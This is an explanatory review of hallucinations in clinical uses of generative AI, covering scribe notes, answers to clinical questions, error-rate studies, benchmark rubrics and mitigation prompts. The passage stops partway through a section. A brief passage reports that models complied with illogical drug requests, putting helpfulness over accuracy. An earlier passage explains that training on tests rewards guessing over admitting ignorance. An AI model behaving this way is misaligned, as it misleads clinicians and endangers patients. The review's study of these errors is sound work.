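# Hallucinations in clinical uses of generative AI, and whether instructions and training reduce them

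## What a clinical hallucination is and where instructions could act

In medicine, a hallucination is a statement in AI-generated text that is false or that the text's source does not support. Examples include a note stating that a patient has no drug allergies when the patient reported one, and a confident answer giving a dose that no guideline recommends. Clinicians encounter hallucinations because large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar products, now draft their notes and letters and answer their questions. Developers, health services and regulators try to limit these errors, and instructions are one of the cheapest ways to do so. A developer can tell the model not to invent information, or a hospital can tell clinicians how to ask and what to check. How much an instruction can achieve depends on what causes the errors and where in the process the instruction takes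 effect.

### How a model writes, and why fluent text can be false

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece from the developer's instructions, the transcript or question, and the words already written. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model learns these probabilities from an enormous body of text, so words that usually come next in similar text get higher probabilities. No step in this process checks the finished sentence against the patient or a textbook, so a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one.

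*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns the patterns of language. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can reproduce them only if they appeared often enough in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In the second stage, developers tune the model against tests that mostly award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

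A tool that drafts a note has an easier task because the facts about the patient are in its input and it doesn't need to recall them, but it still makes errors. Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three, even though the word was in the prompt. A plausible clinical parallel is the phrase "no known drug allergies", which is so common in medical notes that it is a likely continuation almost regardless of what the patient said.

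Rewording the request fixes some of these errors but not others. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose telling them apart by asking the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording brings out the right answer, the model contained the information and the original wording failed to retrieve it. If every wording produces a confident wrong answer, the information is probably absent or out of reach, and they call the error a confabulation. Seven existing correction methods that rely on signs of uncertainty repaired about 30% of the detected errors that rewording can fix and 4% of the confabulations. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain supplied no missing facts, but it cut confabulations from 36% to 4% of the questions that the models had first got wrong, because the models now expressed doubt under at least one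 wording. These were trivia questions put to two fairly small models, so the percentages are weak evidence about clinical products. The distinction is still useful because a prompt can bring out information that the model already has, or turn a false answer into an admission of ignorance, but it cannot supply a fact that is in neither the model nor the input.

### Drafting from a source and answering questions

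Most of the clinical products at issue do one of two jobs. Some draft from a source. An ambient scribe transcribes a consultation and has a language model write the note or letter, while other tools summarise a patient's record or prepare a discharge summary. Such a draft can naturally be checked against the transcript or record behind it. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, all employees of the scribe maker Tortus, had doctors compare each sentence of a generated note with the transcript. The doctors labelled a sentence a hallucination if the transcript did not support it.

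Other products answer clinical questions, such as which drug to use or when to refer a patient. Their answers are judged against medical knowledge, or a chosen part of it. Many makers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software fetches passages from a selected body of documents, such as national guidelines, and the model answers from them. These answers can be judged on whether they match the documents and on whether they are true.

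The opposite failure is an omission, where the output leaves out relevant information that was available to the system. For a question-answering tool, this includes wrongly replying "I cannot answer". Asgari and colleagues call either kind of error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise.

An invented consultation shows the differences. A 58-year-old woman tells her GP she has had a dry cough for three weeks. Two months ago she started ramipril, a blood pressure tablet. Penicillin gave her a rash as a child, and her husband uses an inhaler for asthma. The GP listens to her chest and finds it clear, but does not say so. The GP then says the ramipril may be causing the cough, replaces it with losartan, and asks her to come back for a chest X-ray if the cough lasts another three weeks. The scribe produces a draft.

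| In the draft | In the consultation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Dry cough for three weeks" | The patient said this | Supported |
| "No known drug allergies" | She reported a rash after penicillin | Major hallucination |
| "Uses an inhaler" | Her husband does | Major hallucination |
| "Cough disturbs her sleep" | Nobody mentioned sleep | Minor hallucination |
| "Chest clear" | True, but nobody said it | Hallucination against the transcript, not against the world |
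| "Cough caused by ramipril" | The GP said "may be" | Hallucination under a strict rule |
| Nothing about an X-ray | The GP gave a time limit | Major omission |

Asgari and colleagues sort hallucinations into four types, each with an example in the table. The allergy line is a negation because it denies an important fact. The inhaler line is a contextual error, which mixes up unrelated matters. The sleep line is a fabrication, and the ramipril line states a cause without explicit support. The chest finding also fits their definition of fabrication, although it is true. Conversely, if the patient had given the wrong name for her tablet, a draft that repeated it would match the transcript but be false.

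### Where the definitions diverge

The ramipril line raises a harder problem, because a good note contains the doctor's inferences. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the company Augnito Research (2026) generated notes from 100 transcripts and had a language model judge them under two rules. The stricter rule counted anything not explicitly stated as a hallucination, and the average rate was 35%. The looser rule accepted paraphrases, brand names for generic drugs and medically reasonable inferences, and the judge could look up terms in a clinical knowledge base. The rate was then 9%, close to the 10% that human annotators found. Under the looser rule, "likely peptic ulcer" is supported when the patient describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids, but a family history of diabetes is a hallucination when the patient has denied any family history. The company has an interest in the lower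 figure, but the agreement with human annotators suggests that the stricter rule does count a good deal of ordinary clinical writing as hallucination. The risk of the looser rule is that a model's guess can pass for the doctor's judgement.

Question-answering tools produce a different disagreement. Suppose the GP, before deciding, had asked a guideline tool which drug could replace ramipril. The answer "lisinopril, which does not cause a cough" is false, because lisinopril is in the same class and can cause the same cough. The answer "I do not have enough information" is an omission if the right passage is in the tool's library. The disagreement is about a third answer, "losartan", which is correct but has no supporting passage in the library.

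The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, calls this a "faithfulness hallucination" in two reports from its AI Airlock, a programme that tests regulation on real products. The pilot report, *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report Final* (2025), describes it as correct information that is unfaithful to the source material. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025), which records an expert discussion and is not a policy, describes it as accurate output that lies outside the system's intended scope or training data. The regulatory concern is that such an answer comes from the underlying general-purpose model, which nobody has approved as a medical device and whose next answer may be wrong.

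Other papers usually use the term for something more serious. In *CuraView* (2026), a paper on checking discharge summaries, a faithfulness hallucination is a statement that contradicts the patient's record. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, do not count answers like the losartan one as hallucinations. They label a claim "cross-source" if an outside source supports it and their guideline library does not contradict it. Their automatic checker rejected 606 claims, of which 50 were cross-source. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, reviewed 21 publications and found no consensus on how to define the term in practice, which they think makes it hard to compare studies or judge whether a remedy works.

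### From the consultation to the patient

Information passes from the input to the model, then through any checks built into the product, the clinician's review and the record before it reaches the patient. An error can enter or be removed at several of these steps.

A scribe works from recorded speech and whatever the product takes from the health record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2026), written for organisations adopting these tools, lists accents, speech disorders, rapid talk and badly placed microphones as possible causes of transcription errors. A model that faithfully summarises an incorrect transcript will still produce a false note. The model also adds errors of its own, such as turning a patient's hypothetical remark into a confirmed diagnosis.

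An automatic check may come next, often by a second model that compares each claim with the source and rewrites those that fail. This check removes errors but can also introduce them. In Masimov and colleagues' pipeline, the correction step introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors left in the final answers.

The clinician then reads the draft. NHS England expects users to review and approve every output before it is used further. This is the last time someone who was in the room checks the text against what happened. After approval, the product may write the note into the record, attach clinical codes and generate letters. The next doctor who reads "no known drug allergies" has no transcript to check it against.

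### Four things that "instructions" can mean

The word "instructions" covers four different texts, with different readers.

The *built-in prompt* is text that the developer puts in front of every request to the model, usually out of the user's sight. One of the prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested included the instruction "DO NOT ADD any content that isn't specifically mentioned IN THE TRANSCRIPT". It also included an instruction to write "NOT MENTIONED" where the transcript lacked the information. Text meant to make a model avoid, question or flag unsupported content is a mitigation prompt. It acts at the model step, on every draft, whether or not the clinician has had any training.

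A *prompting guide* advises users on how to word a request and what information to supply. It works only if people read, remember and follow it, and it acts on the model's input. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) separates hallucinations caused by vague or misleading prompts from those that persist when the prompt is well organised. A guide can help most with those caused by vague prompts. Supplying more information can also help. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), a test of models that read medical images, adding the clinical context lowered the hallucination rate from 84% to 67%, which is still very high. For a scribe, the equivalent advice is about what clinicians say aloud. If a GP says "your chest sounds clear", a line in the draft that would have been unsupported becomes supported, without any change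 to the software.

Many products also let users type their own instructions, for example to change the style of a letter. NHS England warns that such a request can lead a scribe to suggest a diagnosis, which is beyond its intended purpose, even when the user did not intend this.

The *instructions for use* are the information that a manufacturer must supply on a medical device's purpose, limits, warnings and correct operation. Under UK rules, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on the purpose the manufacturer states in these instructions, on the label and in its advertising. Buyers, managers and clinicians read the instructions, which can keep a hospital from using a tool for a task it does not suit. Clinicians can also learn from them what to verify. The instructions do not change what the model writes unless the developer also builds the same limits into the product. The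 MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* (2026) notes that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine a model's output, especially without guardrails.

A *warning on the screen*, such as a line under the draft that asks the user to check it for errors, appears after the model has finished writing, so it can only change how carefully the clinician reviews the draft.

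### Two effects and one formula

Instructions can therefore do two separate things. They can lower the rate at which a model produces unsupported statements, and they can lower the share of those statements that gets through to the record. A built-in prompt works on the rate. Education can work on both, since it may change what users ask or say and also what they catch. In words, the errors reaching the record equal the number of statements produced, times the hallucination rate, times the share of hallucinations that every later check misses. In symbols:

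**E = N × h × m**

Here *N* is the number of statements, *h* is the fraction of them that are hallucinations, and *m* is the fraction of hallucinations that all the checks miss. If a clinician reviews the output after an automatic check, *m* is the share of hallucinations that the software misses times the share of those that the clinician also misses. The clinician's share has to be based on the errors the software missed. Those errors may well be subtler, so a clinician's success rate on a random set of errors could overstate how many of them the clinician would catch.

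The rate and the total have to use the same unit. Asgari and colleagues count sentences, the MHRA's pilot counts whole answers, and Masimov and colleagues count single claims, so a rate from one cannot be combined with a total from another. It also makes sense to calculate *E* separately for major hallucinations, since one missing allergy matters more than a thousand harmless errors about sleep.

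The formula assumes that checks only remove errors, but the correction step in Masimov and colleagues' pipeline shows that they can also add some. It also treats *h* and *m* as independent, although they may not be. Participants in the MHRA's workshop warned that overreliance can make clinicians complacent, an effect known as automation bias. If reviewers relax as drafts improve, *m* rises while *h* falls.

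It does not include omissions. A developer can reduce *h* to zero with a tool that refuses every question. An early version of SmartGuideline, the guideline tool in the MHRA's pilot, had a milder form of this problem. It produced no hallucinations in testing but often failed to answer when the information was there. The workshop participants compared this trade-off to setting the threshold of a diagnostic test, where fewer false alarms mean more missed cases. Some thought a missing fact could do as much harm as a false one, particularly when the clinician has no sign that anything is missing.

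## How often generated clinical text contains unsupported statements

Published hallucination rates for clinical text range from zero to 47%. Much of the variation comes from what researchers count. Some report the percentage of sentences that contain an error, while others report the percentage of whole notes, or of clinicians who have come across an error. Researchers also disagree about whether a reasonable inference counts as an error. The models differ too, and newer ones have replaced nearly all of them. The most detailed count is of errors in consultation notes.

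### A count of 12,999 sentences

Asgari and colleagues at Tortus ran 18 experiments on notes that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote from transcripts, most of them from a public set of mock primary care consultations. Each experiment used 25 transcripts, for 450 notes in all, and most tested a different prompt or workflow. Tortus recruited 50 doctors and paid them £5 a note. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for hallucinations and marked each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

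Hallucinations made up 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and 84 of them (44%) were major. The notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions (17%) were major. The two rates have different denominators, so they are easier to compare per note. The average note contained 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, since a larger share of hallucinations are major. That is true of any single error, but the average note had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations (0.64 against 0.19), so a developer who tracked only hallucinations would miss most of the major errors.

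Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations and negations 30%. Asgari and colleagues worry most about negations, because someone who later has only the note to read may be unable to tell which version is true. The plan, which tells colleagues and patients what to do next, contained more major hallucinations than any other section of the note.

The 1.47% figure averages very different experiments, so it does not describe any one product. One configuration produced 3 hallucinations in 25 notes and another produced 54. The average also includes an experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes from the transcripts. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions, but these clinicians had not been present at the consultations, and a doctor writing up their own patient might do better. Tortus has an interest in low rates, and its own senior clinicians made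 the final decision on disputed sentences. However, the company published its prompts and reported the configurations that performed badly.

### From sentences to notes

Clinicians sign whole notes, so they need to know how many notes contain an error. If each sentence has the same chance *p* of being a hallucination, and the sentences are independent of each other, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is:

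**P = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

With *p* = 0.0147 and a note of 30 sentences, about the average length in this study, *P* is 36%. The rate for major hallucinations was 0.65% per sentence, which gives a *P* of 18%. Even at these low per-sentence rates, roughly one note in three needs a correction, and about one in six needs an important one.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because errors come in clusters. If a scribe attributes a husband's inhaler to the patient, that one mistake may produce three hallucinated sentences in the same note. The history may list an inhaler, the assessment may mention asthma, and the plan may tell the patient to continue treatment.

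Hallucination rates also differed between experiments. The worst configuration averaged 2.2 hallucinations per note, and the other 17 averaged 0.3. Calculating the two groups separately lowers the estimated share of notes with at least one hallucination from 35% to 31%, at the study's average note length. The share would be lower still if hallucinations clustered within notes, and it would be 42% if every hallucination were in a different note.

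The same total number of errors could mean that four notes in ten have one error each, or that one note in ten has four. When errors cluster, as in the second case, a checker who finds one has good reason to look for more in the same note.

### What physicians found in their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers real consultations, which are less tidy than mock ones. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an ambient scribe to draft 7,545 notes, and they rated 356 of the drafts for errors. Of the rated drafts, 41 (11.5%) contained a hallucination, 64 (18%) left out something the physician would have included, and 33 (9.3%) contained what the survey called an accidental inclusion. About two-thirds had no problems.

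The physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Nine drafts (2.5%) had a hallucination rated 4 or 5, and 19 (5.3%) had an error of any type rated that high. Errors rated 4 included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the physician's plan, and a statement that the patient had diabetes. If the rated drafts were typical, about 190 of the 7,545 drafts contained a hallucination rated 4 or 5. That estimate rests on nine drafts, so chance alone could put the true number between about 100 and 360.

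The 11.5% is far below the 36% calculated from Asgari and colleagues' sentences, but the two studies defined hallucinations differently. At Davis, a hallucination had to be both inaccurate and undiscussed. A true finding that nobody had said aloud, such as "chest clear", would not count. The husband's inhaler would not count either, because someone did mention it. One physician reported a similar error, in which the draft listed an anxiety drug for the patient that the spouse was taking. Such misattributions counted as accidental inclusions in the survey, but Asgari and colleagues would call them contextual hallucinations. Adding the inclusions to the hallucinations would raise the Davis figure to as much as 21%, depending on how many drafts had both.

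The methods differed as well. The Davis physicians had been at the visit, so they could recognise a false statement that sounded plausible. But they did not check each sentence against a transcript, and they typically rated the drafts about four hours after the visit, so they surely missed some errors. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the project team had asked for.

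All these figures describe drafts before correction. The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians had left 143 of them (15%) unchanged, but the data do not show whether those 143 contained errors.

### Why a staff survey cannot give a rate

The 47% figure comes from *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated a 16-week trial at Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service in Australia. In the trial, 100 outpatient clinicians had access to a scribe and used it in 7,499 consultations. Forty-three of them answered a survey, and 47% of those reported hallucinations. A fifth of the clinicians who reported hallucinations, or about four people, said they occurred frequently.

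This figure is a share of clinicians, and it depends heavily on how many drafts each one saw. Clinicians in the trial averaged 75 consultations each. If only 1% of drafts contained a hallucination, someone who read 75 drafts would have a 53% chance of seeing at least one. At the Davis rate of 11.5% per draft, the chance would be over 99.9%.

The survey also can't establish that the Gold Coast scribe hallucinated in fewer than 1% of its drafts. Use was very uneven, with participants averaging 162 consultations in endocrinology and 7 in orthopaedics. Some clinicians will have missed or forgotten hallucinations. More than half of those in the trial did not answer, and those who had seen an error may have been keener to reply. A wide range of hallucination rates per note could have produced the same 47%.

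The survey is more useful for the kinds of error it found. Clinicians described undiscussed medications and tests, drug allergies, weights and blood pressures, living arrangements, smoking status, and information about the care of an unrelated disease. One wrote that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own".

Memon and colleagues also had a senior clinician on the project team compare 18 scribe notes with the transcripts. The notes averaged 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination, or three points lost across the 18 notes. They scored slightly lower on general accuracy than the clinicians' own notes of the same consultations (4.67 against 4.83), but higher on overall quality. With one reviewer and 18 notes, these scores can rule out a scribe that constantly invents things, but not one that does so in one note out of ten.

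### Answers to clinical questions

A natural error rate, meaning the rate when nobody has set out to produce errors, is hard to find for tools that answer questions. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,077 health questions that people actually ask, including some that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. They then told GPT-3.5 to write plausible wrong answers. About three-quarters of the answers contain hallucinations as a result, so this figure is not a natural error rate.

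The study does measure how well people and models recognise such answers. The researchers gave a sample of 500 to people with a degree in health or medicine and to laypeople. On questions from a health website, the experts judged 81% of the answers correctly and the laypeople 67%. On the questions from the public, which were longer and messier, the figures fell to 59% and 51%. GPT-4, now an old model, scored 57% on both. If experts find it this hard to spot errors in answers to realistic questions, any estimate of the natural error rate that relies on a single expert's reading of each answer is probably too low.

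Another widely quoted finding is that more than half of results on medical benchmarks are inconsistent. It comes from *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026), which tested 16 open models on several sets of multiple-choice questions, including Med-HALT, a set of medical questions for measuring hallucination. The researchers shuffled the answer options without changing the questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but individual answers did. Llama 2 13B Chat, for example, scored about 35% in every order, but on 61% of the questions its answer differed in at least one order.

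This figure measures instability and does not directly measure how often the models were wrong. A question counts as inconsistent if any two orderings produce different answers, so trying more orderings can only raise the figure. The test is also far from clinical use, because the models did not write answers. The software recorded which option each model gave the highest probability. The models are also outdated. They include GPT-J from 2021, and the newest are small versions of Llama 3, one of which was inconsistent on only 31% of the Med-HALT questions.

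A current product could still change its answer to a particular patient's question while its average score stays steady, and a benchmark that reports only the average will not reveal this. Ganesh and colleagues found that a model consistently answered 15% to 20% of questions correctly, well below its headline accuracy.

#### What the 2026 health evaluations measure

When developers test their newer models on health questions, the headline results are usually scores for the quality of the whole answer. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, as close to the company's best models of the time on a combination of health evaluations. These include HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, in which physicians write a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good answer should or shouldn't contain. A language model then awards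 points for each item. The score covers communication, completeness and advice on when to seek care, as well as accuracy.

A high score of this kind does not imply a low hallucination rate. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Rubrics Fail* by taking answers that OpenAI's o3 model had written to benchmark questions and having another model insert a single error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, without changing the rest. They then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers per answer, and in 80% of their reviews they said the error would change diagnosis or management.

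On all three benchmarks, the original and altered answers most often tied. Farrow and colleagues summarised the results with a measure that equals 1 if the original always scores higher and 0.5 if the rubric scores do not distinguish the two. The measure was 0.60 for HealthBench and close to 0.5, the level expected by chance, for HealthBench Professional.

Rubrics miss some errors because they can penalise only what their writers thought of. A rubric probably has an item about sending a patient with chest pain to hospital, but it is unlikely to have one for every dose that a model might get wrong. The reviewers agreed unanimously that some kinds of error, including wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds, could change care. These were among the errors the rubrics missed most often. HealthBench Professional also has only about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench.

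A more direct approach is to split an answer into claims and look up each one. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, a leaderboard page, lists such results from February 2026. GPT-5.2 at its high setting had a rate of 2.37 for claims that the evidence refuted and 2.78 for claims that remained uncertain. These are probably percentages of claims. An older open model, Baichuan-M2, had 5.73 and 5.43. This is weak evidence because the leaderboard reports other people's results with little detail, and OpenAI has since released newer models. If the figures are right, a GPT-5.2 answer with 20 claims would have a 38% chance of containing at least one refuted claim, again assuming independence.

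Automatic lookup misses some errors and may flag correct claims. Farrow and colleagues tested it on 380 pairs of answers that the rubrics had scored equally. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, which had no planted errors. Either more than half of o3's answers contained a real error or the checker was too strict, and a person would have to verify the flags to find out which.

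### Whether a reasonable inference is an error

The same uncertainty affects the rates for clinical notes, where it has led to a dispute. *Beyond Literal Summarization* defends the generated notes. It reports a rate of 35% when statements are judged literally and 9% when they are judged more loosely, and many of the statements that account for the difference are hard to object to. The literal judge rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril.

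More broadly, the company argues that if developers tune their products against a literal judge that penalizes every translation and inference, the models will learn to produce something closer to a transcript. Such a note would be faithful but less useful, and it might leave out the working diagnosis that explains the treatment.

The looser rule also accepts much more serious unsupported statements. In the company's sample consultation, a man describes burning stomach pain and the doctor orders tests. The generated note adds that the doctor should consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persist, which the doctor never said. The looser judge accepted the line because guidelines recommend it, but a medical record should include it only if this doctor planned it, and a colleague who reads the note later will assume so. Under Asgari and colleagues' definition, the line is a fabrication,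 and it appears in the plan, where their reviewers found major hallucinations most often.

The same note contains a subtler example. The patient says that he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records "a 15 pack-year history". A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, so the number is correct only if he smoked a pack a day, and nobody asked how much he smoked. The note therefore adds a fact, though the change looks like the kind of translation into medical language that the company defends. Doctors use pack-years to decide who should have lung cancer screening, so an unsupported number can matter.

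The company's strongest evidence is that the looser judge and the human annotators objected to nearly the same share of statements on average. But these averages could match even if the judge and the annotators objected to different statements. For example, two reviewers could each reject a tenth of a note without rejecting any of the same statements.

The dispute over inference also doesn't explain why even the 9% is so much higher than Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%, since their doctors also looked for evidence in the transcript. Asgari and colleagues measured the rate per sentence, while the 9% is a rate per claim. A sentence often contains several claims and is a hallucination if any of them is unsupported, so the rate per sentence should normally be at least as high. The remaining explanations are that the notes with the 9% rate really were worse, or that Asgari and colleagues' doctors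 accepted inferences that the written definition excludes. The second is quite plausible, because clinicians use clinical judgment when they read notes, but nobody has had both groups review the same notes.

*TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that hold online consultations, uses a different and very narrow definition of a severe hallucination. The agent must make a definite statement about the patient that nothing the patient said earlier supports, and the statement must concern a time, a quantity, a test result or the details of a medication. Rewordings, equivalent summaries and rough approximations do not count. An invented history of diabetes would apparently not qualify, even though a physician at Davis rated that error 4 out of 5 for potential harm.

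*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) applies a much broader rule to the reasoning that models give on clinical tasks. A language model splits each explanation into single claims and checks them against a reference and a library of about 347,000 medical passages. A claim counts as a contradiction if either source refutes it, and as a fabrication if neither source supports or refutes it. A true statement missing from both sources would therefore count as a fabrication.

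That paper also calculates the share of bad claims in each case and then averages those shares, which can change the result considerably. If one explanation has one bad claim out of two and another has none out of eighteen, the mean of the shares is 25%, but only 5% of all the claims are bad. The 25% describes a typical case, while the 5% is the figure a reader needs to estimate the total number of errors.

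### When the model has every fact it needs

At the low end of the range, *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) found no clinical hallucinations in 135 letters. Doctors in the United States often have to send an insurer such a letter to get approval before a treatment can begin. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote 45 letters about invented patients. The prompt supplied the diagnosis and its code, the requested drug and dose, and the full history of earlier treatments.

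This fits the idea that a model is less likely to invent facts when it is given them. But the evidence is weaker than a full check of 135 letters would provide, because Awan and Raza compared every drug, dose, value and trial with the source in only five. If a thorough check of all 135 had found nothing, the true rate would very probably be below about 2% of letters, whereas finding nothing in five is compatible with a rate as high as 45%. Automatic scoring of the other letters confirmed that they contained the right codes, drugs and doses, but it did not rule out unsupported additions.

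About half the letters from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained the billing codes that insurers use to process a request, although the prompt had no field for them. The codes must have come from the models' training. They may have been correct, but the hallucination check did not cover them, and under a strict definition they are unsupported either way. GPT-4o included no billing codes, which avoids that risk but leaves the letter incomplete.

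Awan and Raza expect more hallucinations in practice, where records are incomplete and a model may fill the gaps. An Australian experiment with medication histories suggests that gaps can also lead to omissions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), pharmacists wore camera glasses while interviewing people who played patients and had their medicines with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a form from the recordings. With sound and video, it got 36 of 2,160 fields wrong (1.7%) and left out 10. With sound alone, it got 52 wrong (2.4%) and left out 358.

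Most of the missing items were details such as tablet strengths, which are printed on the box but seldom read aloud. Without a view of the box, the model mostly reported the information as missing. The small rise in wrong entries could have been due to chance. Even with complete input, the model made important errors, such as recording "nil known" for a patient with a prawn allergy. The form probably helped because, unlike prose, it gave the model an obvious place to leave a gap.

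### The figures side by side

The table gives each rate with its unit and definition. Rates with different units cannot be ranked against each other. All the rates are historical, because newer versions have replaced every model in the table.

| Source | Task | Unit | What counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes from mostly mock consultations | Note sentence | No evidence in the transcript | GPT-4 (2023 version) | 1.47%; major 0.65% |
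| Asgari and colleagues | The same notes | Transcript sentence | Relevant but left out of the note | GPT-4 (2023 version) | 3.45%; major 0.58% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Clinic notes | Whole draft | Inaccurate and undiscussed, in the physician's judgement | Commercial scribe, 2024 | 11.5%; serious 2.5% |
| Memon and colleagues | Outpatient notes | Clinician answering a survey | Reported hallucinations during the trial | Commercial scribe, 2024 | 47% of 43 people |
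| *Beyond Literal Summarization* | Consultation notes | Claim, averaged over notes | Not stated explicitly; or neither stated nor reasonably inferred | Unnamed language model | 35%; or 9% |
| Menz and colleagues | Medication histories | Field in a form | Wrong compared with a pharmacist's record | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7% with video; 2.4% with sound only |
| Awan and Raza | Letters to insurers | Letter | Invented drug, trial, clinical value or insurer policy, or wrong diagnosis code | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 135, with 5 checked in full |
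| Wizwand | Answers to health questions | Probably a claim | Refuted by evidence | GPT-5.2 High | 2.37, probably a percentage |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Multiple-choice medical questions | Question | Answer changes with the order of options | Larger open models, up to Llama 3 8B | 31% to 61% inconsistent, which is not an error rate |

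## What prompts and prompting guides change in the output

The wording of a prompt can change how many errors a model makes. Asgari and colleagues found that error rates varied widely between configurations of one model, but those configurations differed in workflow as well as wording, so the experiments only suggest that wording matters. Other researchers have changed only the instructions. Some models improved greatly, but some revisions reduced one kind of error while adding another.

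### How an instruction changes the text

Because a model's instructions feed into the probability of every next word, an instruction makes some continuations more likely and others less likely.

The simplest kind of instruction lets the model leave a gap where information is missing. If nobody in the consultation mentioned allergies, a rule such as Tortus's "NOT MENTIONED" gives the model an acceptable alternative to the stock phrase "no known drug allergies".

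A developer can also restrict the model to its source, to keep it from adding statements that are common in clinical notes but that nobody said. In one of Tortus's tests, described in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a note recorded advice to seek medical attention if symptoms got worse, although the transcript contained no such advice.

For tools that answer questions, the prompt can ask the model to question what the user has said. Reminding the model that the user may be wrong makes it more likely to object to a false premise, which models otherwise often accept. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a test in which five models from OpenAI and Meta complied with illogical requests about drugs, although they had the facts to challenge them. Danielle Bitterman, the study's corresponding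 author, says that general-purpose models tend to put helpfulness ahead of critical thinking.

None of these instructions guarantees anything, because none adds a step that checks the result. The model has to identify unsupported statements through the same process that produces them. The instruction can also conflict with the rest of the prompt. If a developer tells a model to add nothing but also to complete every section of a long template, the model can't do both when a section has no content.

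### A test with invented details

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis*, tested whether cautioning models makes them flag false information. They wrote 300 brief descriptions of imaginary patients, which physicians validated. Each description contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition, and had a shorter and a longer version with the same medical content.

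They gave these cases to six models under three conditions (default settings, an added mitigation prompt, and a temperature of zero), which produced 5,400 outputs. The mitigation prompt was a one-line caution that the information provided might be inaccurate, according to *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. The researchers counted a hallucination if a model elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining what the non-existent test result meant.

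The caution lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 53% to 23%. If the averages weight all six models equally, the other five went from about 69% to 48%, so GPT-4o improved more than the others did on average, despite starting with the lowest rate. In Mount Sinai's announcement, Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, says the caution cut errors "nearly in half". That overstates the average reduction, which was a third, and understates GPT-4o's, which was more than half.

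Omar and colleagues also report hallucination rates of 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. That range cannot include the results with the mitigation prompt, because GPT-4o's rate with it was 23%. Medical Economics (2025) describes 82% as the rate without safeguards.

Changing the temperature made no significant difference. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next word, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The most probable word can be false, so a low temperature doesn't necessarily make a model more factual, though people sometimes recommend it for that purpose. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of elaborating on one invented detail and a 40% chance of elaborating on another. At temperature zero, to simplify a little, it would always elaborate on the first and never on the second. Its answers would be more consistent, but the average error rate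 across the two would still be 50%.

#### Why these are not everyday error rates

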